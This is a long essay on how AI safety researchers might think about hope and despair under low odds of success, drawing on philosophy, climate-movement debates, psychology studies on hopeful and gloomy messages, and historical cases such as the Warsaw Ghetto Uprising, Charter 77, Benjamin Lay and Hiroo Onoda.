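Ruby and Ladish both hope by the standard account, but Martin's account shows better where they differ. Both think a few per cent chance of success is enough to justify working, but only Ladish thinks it also justifies feeling better. Ruby thinks the work is justified because miracles can happen and somebody should be ready to use them.

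A 5% chance is better than none, so Ladish is right that someone can take a little comfort from it without making a mistake. But Ruby is right to worry about how much comfort people take. The researcher can check her own reaction by imagining that a surgeon has given her the same odds. If 5% would terrify her in the hospital but reassures her at work, she probably doesn't believe her own estimate.

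Ruby also notices that people may be tempted to do the opposite and raise their p(doom), because uncertainty is hard to bear and bad news hurts more when they are still hoping for good news. Red resists hope for a similar reason. A p(doom) of 99% can therefore be as self-serving as one of 1%.

### Havel's certainty

The Czech playwright Václav Havel described a kind of hope that doesn't depend on odds. He was speaking in interviews in 1985 and 1986, when he was a dissident under a communist government and had already been in prison. In the passage on the Havel Center's *Disturbing the Peace* page, he calls hope "the certainty that something makes sense, regardless of how it turns out", and says it is different from a forecast or optimism.

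By most of the definitions above, this isn't hope, because people hope for outcomes they are unsure of, while Havel is sure that an activity is worth doing. If the researcher learned that humanity could not survive, she would have to stop hoping that it would, but she could still be certain, as Havel is, that her work made sense. Some philosophers would still call this hope. Gabriel Marcel, for one, distinguished "I hope" from "I hope that". But it is a different reason to act from hope for an outcome, and works more like de Beauvoir's conviction that people need no outside guarantee of their goals.

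Havel's idea of hope, the certainty that something makes sense however it turns out, supports some activities more than others. Telling the truth under a dictatorship makes sense even if the dictatorship lasts, because people who live among lies are better off for hearing it. Safety research makes sense mainly because it might help prevent a disaster, so a researcher who shares Havel's certainty still needs to estimate what her work achieves.

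Havel also said that hope is deeper when people show it in less promising situations. This is fair praise for prisoners, but it would be bad advice for choosing projects, because a researcher who followed it would pick a project with a 1% chance of success over an equally valuable one with a 5% chance.

Havel's later essay, *Never Hope Against Hope* (1993), describes something closer to ordinary hope. In it he tells how he fell into a sewer in the dark, about two months before he became president. For half an hour he could barely keep his nose above the surface, while people held out arms, legs and clothing for him to grab. Then somebody thought of a ladder. The essay repeats much of his earlier definition of hope, but it replaces working for something "because it is good" with working "for something to succeed". The new wording suits the story better, because the people around the sewer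 kept trying things until one worked, rather than being content that rescuing him made sense.

### When despair is fitting

Despair in the ordinary sense is much worse than what Sartre meant by the word. Menges and Altehenger (2025), in *The Value of Climate Despair*, describe it as an intense emotion that, unlike disappointment, is never slight. A person in despair wants something, thinks it very unlikely or impossible, and sees its absence as a great loss. This hurts badly and often saps her motivation to act.

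Philosophers disagree about whether despair rules out hope, and some think despair requires hope. Menges and Altehenger allow that someone can despair over a coming loss and still think she might do something to prevent it. They distinguish this from despair over a loss that has already happened. Someone on the Pacific atoll of Kiritimati may despair because rising seas will probably drive her from her home, while someone else may despair over the floods that killed more than 200 people around Valencia in 2024.

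An emotion is fitting if it represents its object correctly, so fear fits a shark but not a harmless spider. Despair about AI is therefore fitting for someone with good grounds for giving humanity a 5% chance of avoiding catastrophe, since the loss would be immense and is very likely. Fear fits better for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%. It also helps to check whether the mood came before the estimate, since Ruby warns that depression makes predictions gloomier.

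Menges and Altehenger say that fitting despair has some value, but not that anyone ought to feel it. It can make people take in how bad things are, and it can give them a "reflective break" in which to rethink their values and look for new strategies. Moellendorf argues in *Hope and Reasons* that hope is almost never required either, and that people may hope only if they have adequate reasons. Two researchers who agree that the chance of success is 5% could therefore respond differently, one with hope and one with despair, without either being wrong about the facts.

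A safety researcher who despairs would be wrong to stop working just because her despair is fitting. It reflects how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be, but whether she should continue depends on what her work can still change.

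## How climate and AI risk movements practise hope

Philosophers ask when the odds justify hope. Some activists answer low odds differently, by treating hope as something people do.

### Macy, Kaba and Solnit

The best-known method comes from *Active Hope*, a 2012 book by Joanna Macy, an American environmental activist and scholar of Buddhism, and Chris Johnstone, a British doctor who teaches resilience. On the Active Hope website, they distinguish thinking a good outcome is likely from wanting it, and they ask people only to want it. Someone who practises active hope looks clearly at the situation, works out what she hopes for, and takes a step towards it. In Resurgence's *The Great Turning*, Johnstone calls hope a direction to head in, since many people no longer feel that things will get better.

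Extinction Rebellion's *Active Hope Sentence Starters* sets out an exercise in which members of the protest movement complete seven sentences, either on paper or aloud to a partner who listens without replying. They begin with what they love and whom they would like to thank, because the designers think gratitude prepares people for disturbing news. Next they name their concerns about the future, a stage called "honoring our pain for the world". They then say what inspires them, what they deeply hope for, what part they would like to play, and what step they will take in the next week.

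An AI safety researcher might say that she fears her company will release a model it can't control, hopes for international inspections, would like to help design them, and will write to an arms-control expert by Friday. The last statement is probably the most useful, because it turns a wish into a task with a date. But the exercise doesn't include comparing that task with others. Macy and Johnstone advise people to let their intentions guide them instead of weighing their chances and acting only when they feel hopeful. This advice may help her start, but it doesn't help her choose between inspections and a laboratory project.

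Mariame Kaba, an American organiser who wants to abolish prisons, is known for the phrase "hope is a discipline". In Beyond Prisons' *Hope Is A Discipline feat. Mariame Kaba*, a 2017 podcast interview, she says that hope isn't an emotion or a kind of optimism, and that it leaves room for sadness and anger. She got the idea from a nun who spoke of hope as something people practise every day. Kaba also tells young organisers that movements don't run on their timeline, and she finds it freeing to be a tiny part of a story whose end she won't see.

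Kaba describes a campaign for Bresha Meadows, who was 14 when she killed her father after years of abuse. If prosecutors had tried Meadows as an adult, she would have faced 25 years to life. Kaba and others publicised the case and helped with the family's costs, and Meadows eventually accepted a plea deal for a few more months in juvenile detention and six months in a mental health facility. Kaba considers the facility another form of confinement, but she supported the family's decision. A movement that is far from abolishing prisons can still help one person.

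Kaba's long view is harder to adopt in AI safety because it assumes that somebody will carry on the work. Her hope also depends on the odds. She believes her side will ultimately win, because more people want justice than oppose it. A researcher who expects humanity to lose can copy Kaba's daily practice but can't share that belief.

The writer Rebecca Solnit bases hope on uncertainty. In the extract from her book in Books from Scotland's *Hope in the Dark* (2017), she argues that nobody knows what will happen and that this leaves room to act. Optimists think everything will be fine without them and pessimists think the opposite, so both have an excuse to do nothing. In an interview with the Buddhist magazine Tricycle, she adds that people who despair also claim to know the future.

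This is a good answer to people who are certain of doom, but a researcher who gives humanity a 5% chance is already uncertain. Uncertainty also doesn't guarantee influence, since the outcome may be nearly settled even if nobody knows which way. Solnit says only that people *may* be able to influence events.

### The climate dispute over doom

Climate activists were arguing about despair well before Yudkowsky's post. The Nation's *Fighting Despair to Fight Climate Change*, from about 2014, discusses Paul Kingsnorth, a former environmental activist who could no longer tell his comrades that one more push would save the world. He helped start a literary project about living through collapse and moved to rural Ireland to grow food. The article's writer admitted to usually avoiding the subject of how bad things are, because people who grasp it may be more likely to hunker down than to rise up.

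Roy Scranton, an American writer who was a soldier in Iraq, called civilisation "already dead". Szumer (2021), in *Existential therapy for the end of civilisation*, traces this to a habit Scranton learned from a samurai manual. Before driving through Baghdad, he would imagine being blown up or shot and tell himself he was already dead, so all that mattered was getting everyone else back alive. He later recommended the same acceptance to whole societies, so they could begin adapting.

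Scranton's habit of imagining his own death made sense in Baghdad partly because other soldiers could survive him. Szumer, who found comfort in Scranton's books, raises a different problem. A person's death is certain and final, whereas "civilisation" and "doom" can mean many things, and most of the futures Scranton fears would still contain cities and governments.

The novelist Jonathan Franzen made a milder case in *The New Yorker* in 2019. He thought it was too late to prevent a climate catastrophe, but he wanted people to keep cutting emissions and also to protect something they loved and had a real chance of saving, such as a community or a wild place.

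The most influential text was *Deep adaptation* (Bendell, 2018), a paper that the University of Cumbria issued without peer review. Jem Bendell, who taught sustainability there, argued that climate change made the near-term collapse of society inevitable. He asked readers to consider what they most wanted to keep, what they should give up, and what older ways of living they could restore. In the blog post *Deep Adaptation & its critics* (2020), a scholar of religion interprets the paper's following as a spiritual movement.

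However, people were making large decisions based on the false claim that runaway warming had made collapse inevitable. Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt denied this claim in *The faulty science, doomism, and flawed conclusions of Deep Adaptation* (July 2020). They belonged to Extinction Rebellion and still thought some form of collapse was plausible unless governments took enormous measures.

Some of Bendell's specific claims also look weaker now. He had repeated one scientist's forecast that the Arctic would lose its summer sea ice within a few years, but there was still summer ice in 2025. He also worried about methane escaping from the Arctic seabed, but in 2021 the United Nations' climate panel judged it very unlikely that frozen methane there would make a detectable difference this century. The panel also expects warming to more or less stop once people stop adding carbon dioxide to the air,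 rather than continue in a runaway process.

Bendell disputed much of the critique in an annotated reply, saying, for example, that universities often release papers this way and that he had never been a spokesman for Extinction Rebellion. But in the revised paper, also from 2020, he says he *believes* the collapse is inevitable. That is an important concession because it lets readers treat the claim as one person's estimate.

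Critics also objected to how such predictions affect people. Szumer quotes the climate scientist Michael Mann saying that doomism may now do more harm than denial. On the website Resilience, Jeremy Lent argued that preparing for doom draws attention away from political and economic change. Bendell's side replied in *Toward radical responses to polycrisis* (2022), also on Resilience, that members of the movement were doing humanitarian work in southern India and growing food in Hungary. They added that the movement is defeatist only if victory means keeping industrial consumer society.

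Those examples show that some believers in collapse keep working, but not how many have stopped. The evidence for Mann's side has a similar gap. Szumer cites a survey in which the share of Australians who thought it was too late to deal with global warming rose from 15% in 2006 to 28% in 2019, but those figures don't show how the belief affected anyone's behaviour.

The writer Mary Annaïse Heglar, whom Szumer also quotes, complained that climate organisations make honest conversation impossible by policing each other's tone and insisting on hopefulness. Szumer suspects that this drives people to writers like Scranton, in which case insisting on hope may spread doomism.

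### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Climate campaigners can partly succeed. Szumer points out that there is a massive difference between 1.5 and 4 degrees of warming. Campaigners who fail to hold warming to 1.5 degrees can still stop it from reaching 2.5, and every tenth of a degree they prevent spares somebody harm. An AI catastrophe, as defined here, either happens or doesn't. Safety work can still delay it, but a researcher who slightly lowers the risk of extinction can't measure the reduction.

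Climate adaptation doesn't apply well to AI risk, either, because nobody can adapt to extinction. Local food and strong communities will help people in a hotter world, and they might help after a lesser AI disaster.

The factual dispute also differs, because Bendell's critics could check his claims against decades of measurements. They could also point to progress, since the worst-case scenario behind many frightening headlines is now implausible, according to The MIT Press Reader's *Don't Let Climate Fatalism Become a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. Nobody can correct a p(doom) of 95%, or of 5%, in this way. People who call AI pessimists "doomists" therefore lack the kind of evidence that climate scientists had for using the word.

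What might carry over is how people react to hopeful and gloomy messages, which psychologists have tested on a large scale.

### What hopeful and gloomy messages do

The largest test is by Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven short interventions or to a control group that read a literary passage. A "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change raised willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. Effects on opinions were much smaller. The most effective intervention for each outcome raised belief in climate change by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and policy support by 2.6 points.

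The researchers also measured effort by letting participants check up to eight pages of numbers for certain combinations, a tedious job in which each completed page paid for planting a real tree. None of the eleven interventions increased the number of pages completed, and the gloomy message appeared to reduce it, possibly by making tree planting seem futile.

However, the interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so participants may have run out of time. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained, while five other interventions now increased planting. Half of all participants completed all eight pages, which left little room for improvement. Gloomy interventions were not the only ones that appeared to reduce tree planting. Writing a letter to a child who would read it in the future also did, although it raised policy support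 the most.

Good news can also reduce motivation. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, first surveyed 574 people and found that their motivation to cut emissions was strongly related to negative emotions and much more weakly related to hope. They then gave 431 people an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about the world's progress in reducing emissions. The optimistic message left people less distressed, less worried about the risk and less motivated than the pessimistic one did. It described how well things were already going, which is a reason to relax. Telling a safety team that its model has passed most of its tests might have the same effect.

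*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 interventions on 7,624 American adults. Six raised people's intentions to act. The strongest asked people to imagine themselves in a bad future that could have been prevented, which made them more afraid and angrier. Imagining a good future brought about by climate action was not among the six. Mann co-wrote the paper, and the result is compatible with his attack on doomism because people could still avoid the bad future.

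Making a plan for a particular action also raised intentions, which is mildly encouraging for the last step of Macy's exercise. But intentions don't always lead to action. The letter to a child came a close second in this experiment, although it had appeared to reduce tree planting in the 63-country study.

*Against the odds* (Bury, Wenzel and Woodyatt, 2019) reports two studies of how hope varies with the perceived chance of success. Among people who cared strongly about climate change, hope rose sharply as soon as success became possible at all, and this hope went with more support for climate action. Less committed people did not show the same pattern. If safety researchers are similar, the difference between no chance and a 2% chance may matter more to their morale than the difference between 2% and 10%. That would help them keep going when forecasts get worse, but it would also make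 hope a poor guide to which project is better, since hope might barely change when the odds differ fivefold. The studies measured support for action, which takes much less commitment than a career.

*Hopium or empowering hope?* (Geiger, Dwyer and Swim, 2023) combined 46 studies of hope and climate engagement, which includes activism, greener habits and support for climate policies. On average, more hopeful people were slightly more engaged, with a correlation of 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation varied greatly depending on what people were hopeful about.

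| What people felt hopeful about | Number of studies | Correlation with engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Actions they could take, alone or with others | 7 | 0.40 |
| A goal or solution | 13 | 0.26 |
| A message they had just received | 9 | 0.25 |
| Life in general | 3 | 0.20 |
| Climate change in general | 9 | 0.13 |
| The problem not being serious | 5 | −0.40 |

The table doesn't show whether hope leads to action. In the experiments, researchers tried to raise people's hope in 33 ways, and on average this increased engagement by only 0.08 standard deviations. With an effect that small, a random person from the hopeful group would be more engaged than a random person from the control group about 52% of the time. Apart from one outlier, the interventions that raised hope most didn't raise engagement most, so hope may have been incidental to the ones that worked.

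Two longer interventions, a training programme and a computer simulation, did much better, with an improvement of 0.49 standard deviations. They are more like a workshop on active hope than a short message is. But neither study had a control group, so some of the improvement may have had other causes.

Acting with other people might also produce hope. In *A wise person plants a tree*, a study of how people in Poland cope with climate change, participants were most hopeful when they talked about protests, while climate summits disheartened them. *Understanding what Australians find fearful and hopeful about climate change* (January 2026) similarly found that people drew hope from seeing others care and change their habits. Spending an afternoon with colleagues who are getting something done may help a discouraged researcher more than reading a hopeful essay.

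Most of this research involved students or members of the public, and few experiments checked whether the effects lasted. Geiger and colleagues found only one study of climate activists. Climate scientists, who know the evidence and work on the problem every day, are perhaps the closest comparison to AI safety researchers. *A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress* describes a project that asked climate scientists how they felt and later asked again. Mentions of hope or optimism rose from 48 to 71. Hope based on specific improvements became less common, though, so scientists may keep describing themselves as hopeful after losing some of their reasons for hope.

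### The Secular Solstice and PauseAI

Each December, people from the rationalist community around LessWrong hold Secular Solstice gatherings, with songs and speeches that usually move from light into darkness and back. Raymond Arnold started the tradition in New York in 2011. AI now features in some of the speeches.

In *For every ailment under the sun*, Duleba draws on her years as a therapist before she joined MIRI. Like Epictetus, she separates what people can control from what they can't, and she puts the end of humanity mostly in the second group. For things in that group, she recommends grief as an activity, in which a person lets the pain come, notices that it peaks and recedes, puts it aside and returns to it later. Duleba has three children and can barely breathe when she thinks that their lives may be cut short, but she has found that she physically can't sustain that level of distress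 for long.

Duleba recommends that people keep striving at things they can control, even things that have nothing to do with AI. She also suggests mixing in plenty of play now instead of working for a reward decades away. Like Macy, she makes room for grief and doesn't promise that things will turn out well. But Macy's exercise ends with a step towards what the person hopes for, whereas Duleba explicitly permits people to leave the big problem to others.

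In another Solstice speech, Speyer asked whether people with terrible odds might as well force themselves to be optimistic, since they have nothing to lose. He answered that they could lose their last chance to enjoy themselves, and that forcing oneself to hold any view is incompatible with a commitment to truth. He then read out part of Yudkowsky's post about dignity, said he didn't know how far he agreed with it, and offered it as "an option".

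PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. Its article *The difficult psychology of existential risk* explains to campaigners why the danger is hard to raise, believe and act on, and warns that fear often sets in only after people have thought about it for a long time. The group also gives campaigners things to do, such as emailing politicians or joining a demonstration at the European Parliament in February 2026.

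One longtime volunteer tells every newcomer that ordinary mental health advice still applies, that action is the antidote to anxiety, and that they should be a source of hope instead of waiting for someone to rescue them. This is close to Macy's idea of hope.

Nobody seems to have published data on whether these practices work. We don't know whether people who attend a Solstice stay in AI safety longer, or whether PauseAI's volunteers become less anxious or more effective. Regulars' opinions wouldn't be enough to answer these questions, because people who find such events unbearable presumably stop coming.

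A trial would be feasible only if the effect was fairly large. Organisers could offer a workshop to half the applicants in January and the rest in June, and compare the two groups in May. They would need about 65 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.49 standard deviations. For an effect of 0.08, the average for attempts to raise hope about climate change, they would need about 2,450 in each group, which may be more than the field could recruit.

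### Whether taught hope dulls judgement

An organisation that teaches hope has an interest in keeping its members, whether or not their work is useful. Volunteers who feel better after a demonstration will probably come to the next one, even if no politician noticed the first. Geiger and colleagues mention the slang word "hopium", a blend of "hope" and "opium", for hope that soothes people without helping them solve the problem. The volunteer's advice that action relieves anxiety is open to the same criticism, because useless action may relieve it just as well.

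Hope can also affect what experts tell the public. A Policy@Manchester (2015) article accused the United Nations' climate panel of "optimistic political spin" for suggesting that the world could limit warming to two degrees at little economic cost. In Quartz's *The way scientists define climate goals*, the policy researcher Oliver Geden complains that scientists have given politicians false hope by saying for 30 years that it is five minutes to midnight. A campaign that announced every year that a treaty was within reach would also create false hope, and eventually its own members would stop believing it.

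The Solstice speeches are some evidence against the cynical view. A group that cared only about keeping its workers would not invite one speaker to tell them they may work on something else, or another to reject forced optimism. But these are only two speeches, and other organisers may choose more rousing ones.

Kaba's hope is riskier for a researcher who tests AI models than for a campaigner. She approvingly cites a preacher's saying that hope means "believing in spite of the evidence and watching the evidence change". This can work in politics, because officials who think a treaty is possible are more likely to turn up and negotiate one. But an AI system doesn't become safer because its developers believe in it.

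Organisers could check whether an event distorts people's judgement by asking for estimates before and after, as a researcher can do for herself. If people leave a Solstice thinking a particular government is more likely to back a treaty than they did when they arrived, and nobody has heard any news, the songs have affected their judgement as well as their mood.

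## What people did in causes that looked hopeless

Organisers who teach hope often tell stories about people who kept going against terrible odds, but the stories don't all support the same conclusion. Some people judged their chances correctly and fought anyway. Others lived to see a victory they had not expected. One man kept fighting for 29 years after his war had ended.

### The Warsaw Ghetto Uprising

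Between July and September 1942, the Germans deported more than 260,000 Jews from the Warsaw Ghetto to the death camp at Treblinka and killed nearly all of them. On 28 July, during the deportations, members of Jewish youth movements founded the Jewish Fighting Organisation. According to a record of the meeting in Echoes & Reflections' *Personal Testimonies* (2017), the only weapon in the ghetto at the time was one pistol.

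By April 1943 about 50,000 people remained in the Warsaw ghetto. The National WWII Museum's *The Warsaw Ghetto Uprising* gives a figure of roughly 1,000 fighters in two rival organisations, though Marek Edelman, one of their leaders, later spoke of only about 200. The fighters did not expect to win. Yitzhak Zuckerman, another leader, said in 1968 that "no one doubted how it was likely to turn out", and Edelman called the uprising "only a choice as to the manner of dying".

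Most people in the ghetto hoped instead to survive. They had spent months building hiding places in attics and cellars, Żbikowski explains in *The 83rd anniversary of the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising*. Even among people preparing for disaster, hope "continued to plague us", according to *Our Last Days in the Warsaw Ghetto*, a memoir in Commentary.

Einwohner (2003), in *Opportunity, honor, and action in the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising of 1943*, argues that the fighters rebelled because they saw no opportunity, whereas sociologists usually expect people to rebel when they see one. In the summer of 1942, many people had opposed resistance because they thought the Germans would spare those who remained if nobody provoked them. Once the fighters were sure that everyone would die, they had much less to lose. This is an exception to the idea that people need hope before they act, but it applies poorly to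 a researcher who gives humanity a 5% chance, because she can still make things worse.

On 19 April, German troops entered the ghetto to clear it, and the fighters drove them out with grenades and bottles of petrol. The Germans came back the same day and soon began burning the ghetto street by street. On 23 April the fighters' commander, Mordechai Anielewicz, wrote to Zuckerman that the dream of his life had come true (Anielewicz, 1943, *The Last Letter From Ghetto Revolt Commander Mordecai Anielewicz, Warsaw*). He also complained that short-range weapons were useless, asked for rifles and explosives, and reported that three companies would go out that night to scout and find arms. He thought nearly everyone in the ghetto would die "sooner or later", but he was still trying to improve his plan.

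Anielewicz died in his headquarters bunker on 8 May, and the Germans declared victory eight days later. Żbikowski reports that they killed 15,000 people and sent more than 35,000 to labour camps around Lublin. That November the SS shot most of the Jews in those camps, so the fighters had been right about what would happen to people who obeyed. Edelman and some others escaped through the sewers. Yad Vashem's *Warsaw Ghetto* describes the uprising as an example for Jews in other ghettos and camps, though the revolts that followed were smaller.

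The money the fighters spent on weapons might have saved lives if spent differently. Edelman said a pistol cost between 3,000 and 15,000 złoty, and his interviewer pointed out that the same money could have hidden one, two or three people outside the ghetto for a month. Edelman answered, "Such a choice was not offered", and added that perhaps this was for the best. The Germans held Warsaw for another 21 months, so at those prices the money for a thousand pistols would have hidden roughly 50 to 140 people for that whole time, if nobody betrayed them. The comparison is rough, partly because the Polish underground supplied some of the weapons, but it suggests that anyone who defends the uprising has to value something besides the lives it saved.

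### Edelman's refusal to rank deaths

Edelman became a heart doctor after the war and came to distrust the heroic version of his own story. *The Banality of Heroism* (Tchorek-Bentall, 2023) traces the change. He and his friends had once thought it shameful that the Jews gassed at Chełmno had not resisted, and his 1945 report on the uprising described bullets raining down on hated German helmets. By the 1970s he was telling the journalist Hanna Krall that the fighters had needed to show the world they were shooting, because people have always considered shooting the highest form of heroism.

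Hanna Krall once suggested to Marek Edelman, a leader of the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising, that the uprising was valuable because it drew attention away from those who had gone to the trains for a loaf of bread. He shouted at her and insisted that those people had died just as honourably as the fighters, and that walking calmly to a train was much harder than running about and shooting.

Żbikowski warns that survivors' memoirs often make events seem more heroic than they were and exaggerate the writer's part. Edelman's later account tends to play down both, which makes it more believable, but Tchorek-Bentall thinks that both Krall's taste and Edelman's memory shaped it.

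### Does force need a chance of success?

Just-war theory, a tradition of thought about when wars are permissible, usually requires a war to have a reasonable prospect of success, because a war that achieves nothing still kills people. Some philosophers apply a similar rule to self-defence, under which a victim may harm an attacker only if the harm has some chance of stopping the attack.

Under the rule, the ghetto fighters seem to have had no right to shoot Germans, because they believed that shooting would not save them. Hardly anyone accepts this conclusion, so either the rule or the way it has been applied must be wrong.

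Seth Lazar, who wrote the entry on war in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks the rule is only a guide. In his view, whether fighting is justified depends on whether the good it achieves outweighs the harm, and whether a less harmful option would do as well. A war with poor prospects usually fails this test, but it can pass if every alternative is worse. The fighters' alternatives were terrible, and while they held out, some people escaped through the sewers and over the walls. Lazar's reasoning can support the fighting if it achieved even a little, but it is hard to extend to a victim who can achieve nothing at all.

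The philosopher Daniel Statman tried to justify resistance even in that case. *Honorable Survivors* (Hereth, 2022) quotes him as saying that the fighters wanted to defend their honour, or what one of their leaders called "three lines in history". An aggressor who treats people as objects threatens their standing as well as their lives. By resisting, they tell the aggressor, themselves and anyone watching that they are not objects. Statman thinks courageous resistance always succeeds in this, even when it is otherwise hopeless, and that the fighters therefore satisfied the rule.

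Honour therefore resembles the Stoic archer's goal of aiming well, which bad luck can't spoil. But Statman uses honour to justify killing, which needs a stronger argument than the archer's goal does.

Joseph Bowen, in *Necessity and Liability*, asks why people should have to harm anyone to affirm their honour if a harmless method would do. The historian Emanuel Ringelblum and his colleagues defended the dignity of the Warsaw ghetto by secretly recording its life and burying the papers. Helen Frowe, whom Bowen also discusses, likes Statman's idea that defending your honour can justify harm, but she limits it. She argues that being treated as a thing someone may kill is less bad than being killed, so defending your honour justifies less harm than defending your life. If she is right, honour alone may not have justified killing anyone.

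Hereth's objection is more troubling. If people can keep their honour without fighting, violence isn't necessary to protect it. If they can't, the people who went quietly to Treblinka lost theirs, and so does a rape victim who doesn't fight back. Hereth finds that conclusion morally atrocious.

Edelman came to the same problem through experience rather than philosophy. Early in the war, he saw two German soldiers put an old Jewish man on a barrel and cut off his beard while a crowd laughed. He decided that the most important thing was never to let anyone push you onto a barrel. But this seems to imply contempt for the old man. Edelman often replied that only the onlookers had lost their dignity. Tchorek-Bentall points out that almost everyone in the ghetto had been both an onlooker and a victim at different times.

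Statman still argues, in *Against Moral Taint* (2021), that honour is the best candidate for what a victim protects when she can't stop the attack. Honour probably explains why many of the fighters fought, but Lazar's view seems safer as a justification because it doesn't imply anything about the people who had no gun. The German troops were taking part in mass murder, and delaying them for even a few hours was worth a great deal.

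### Threats without an oppressor

An AI safety researcher who tests models or drafts treaties isn't using force, so the success condition doesn't apply to her. She might instead look to Statman for a reason to go on when she can't win.

Statman's reason depends on having somebody to defy. Nobody defends her honour against an asteroid, and Camus's Dr Rieux treats plague victims without feeling that the plague has insulted them. A superintelligence might use people as raw material, which sounds like Statman's aggressor. But it might do so without any opinion about what people are worth, and our standing with one another wouldn't depend on its opinion anyway. Of Statman's three audiences, the aggressor wouldn't care and the onlookers would be dead, leaving only the researcher herself and her colleagues for as long as they lived.

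The argument works better against the people who build dangerous systems. If executives believe that their product has a 10% chance of killing everyone and continue without asking anyone's permission, a citizen who objects is insisting that her life isn't theirs to gamble with. That gives her a reason to protest even if they ignore her, but it doesn't help her choose a research project.

It also doesn't justify violence on her part. She can object in many ways that harm nobody, so Bowen's question is easy to answer here. The company's employees are not like soldiers clearing a ghetto. A violent act that wouldn't prevent the catastrophe would also fail the success condition.

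### Charter 77

In January 1977, about 240 people in Czechoslovakia published a declaration called Charter 77. It asked the communist government to respect the human rights agreements it had signed. The signatories said they wanted a dialogue with the authorities and were not founding an organisation or proposing a political programme.

The people who signed Charter 77 in Czechoslovakia had no visible way to change the system. Soviet troops had invaded in 1968 to stop an earlier attempt at reform and were still there. Jan Patočka, a philosopher and one of the Charter's first spokesmen, wrote that people had learned again that some things are worth suffering for. He died in March 1977 after long police interrogations. Other signatories lost their jobs, and Václav Havel spent nearly four years in prison. By 1989 only about 1,900 people had signed, or one in 8,000 of the population.

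Czechoslovak dissidents could achieve some of their aims under communism. They recorded abuses, publicised trials and let prisoners know that others had not forgotten them. In *Disturbing the Peace*, Václav Havel defended an earlier petition for political prisoners against the novelist Milan Kundera, who had portrayed such petitions as gestures. Havel accepted that it had freed nobody, but the prisoners told him after their release how much it had meant to them. The petition would have given them that support even if communism had lasted another fifty years.

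In November 1989, police beat student marchers in Prague, and within days hundreds of thousands of people were demonstrating. Havel was president by the end of December. The Charter didn't cause this on its own. Mikhail Gorbachev had made it clear that Soviet troops would no longer rescue communist governments, and those in Poland, Hungary and East Germany were already giving way. But Charter signatories helped found Civic Forum, the movement that negotiated the handover, so the crowds had representatives they could trust.

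This is close to what Yudkowsky hoped for when he told people to prepare for a miracle they couldn't predict. It is hard to say how much the preparation mattered. More than a thousand people died in Romania's revolution the same month. Dissidents there were few and isolated, but the two countries also differed in many other ways.

### Benjamin Lay

Benjamin Lay was a Quaker who had seen slavery in Barbados before he settled in Pennsylvania in the 1730s. Many leading Quakers there owned slaves. In 1738 he went to their yearly meeting with a sword hidden under his cloak and a hollowed-out book containing a bladder of pokeberry juice. He told the slaveholders that God would punish them, stabbed the book, and splashed the blood-red juice on the people around him.

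The Quakers disowned the abolitionist Benjamin Lay. He moved into a cave-like home, made his own clothes and refused to use anything that slaves had produced. He left no estimate of his chances of success and probably saw no use for one, since he believed slavery was a sin and that he had a duty to say so.

In 1758 the Philadelphia Quakers agreed to discipline members who bought or sold slaves. An early biographer reports that the abolitionist Benjamin Lay, then very ill, said he could now die in peace. He died a few months later. Pennsylvania passed a gradual abolition law in 1780, and the United States ended slavery in 1865, 106 years after his death.

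Marcus Rediker, Lay's biographer, thinks historians have given him too little credit. But quieter Quakers such as John Woolman spent years visiting slaveholders and reasoning with them, and a frontier war in the 1750s convinced many Quakers that they needed to reform. Nobody can separate Lay's contribution from that of the quieter Quakers, since he may have made them seem reasonable, or he may have annoyed people who would have changed their minds sooner without him.

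Lay's example is also less useful to anyone who expects superintelligence soon. His ideas had more than a century to spread after he died, but a researcher who expects superintelligence in five years can't count on persuading the next generation.

### Hiroo Onoda

In December 1944 the Japanese army sent Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda to fight as a guerrilla on Lubang, a small island in the Philippines. His orders forbade him to kill himself. A superior promised that the army would come back for him, however many years it took, and Onoda was still there in 1974.

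Unlike the ghetto fighters, Onoda didn't think his cause was hopeless. He thought Japan was still fighting and would eventually return. In 1945, he and three companions found leaflets saying the war was over, and decided the enemy had forged them. Search parties later left letters and photographs from their families, and Onoda's brother called to him through a loudspeaker, but Onoda concluded the man was an impostor. When he read in newspapers that Japan was prosperous, he took this as a sign that it hadn't surrendered, because he believed the Japanese would all have died first.

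One of Onoda's three companions surrendered, and the other two died in clashes with islanders or police. Onoda and his men are thought to have killed about thirty people on Lubang, most of them civilians.

Onoda's mistake was less stupid than it sounds. Suppose he first thought the war was 100 times as likely to be continuing as to have ended, and each of four messages was ten times as likely to appear if it had ended as if it hadn't. If the messages were independent, the four should have made him think the war was 100 times as likely to be over as not. But if one enemy office could have forged them all, four messages were hardly better evidence than one. He needed evidence that the enemy couldn't fake. In 1974 he told a young Japanese traveller that he would stop fighting if his commanding officer ordered him to. The officer, by then a bookseller, flew to Lubang and read out the order, and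 Onoda laid down his rifle.

Onoda did have a condition for stopping, but he had chosen one that depended on a single man who might easily have died. His case also shows what can go wrong with an internal goal. He was loyal, disciplined and brave, and by his own standards he did his best for 29 years, but he shot farmers who would have been better off if he had tried less hard.

### The lost causes people forget

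Nobody can estimate how often hopeless causes succeed from four examples chosen because they ended differently. Reading more history wouldn't necessarily help, because people remember the causes that succeeded.

Suppose 1,000 small movements each have a 2% chance of success, and 20 succeed while 980 fail. If historians write about 80% of the successes and 5% of the failures, a reader will find 16 successes and 49 failures. She will conclude that such movements succeed about a quarter of the time, which is about twelve times the true rate.

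Charter 77 is famous partly because one of its founders became president. The Warsaw ghetto uprising is famous despite its defeat, but far fewer people have heard of similar efforts, such as the uprising that an underground group planned in the Vilna ghetto but that never took place. Even for Warsaw, Żbikowski notes that the memoirs all come from the Jewish Fighting Organisation, because none of the fighters in the other group survived the war.

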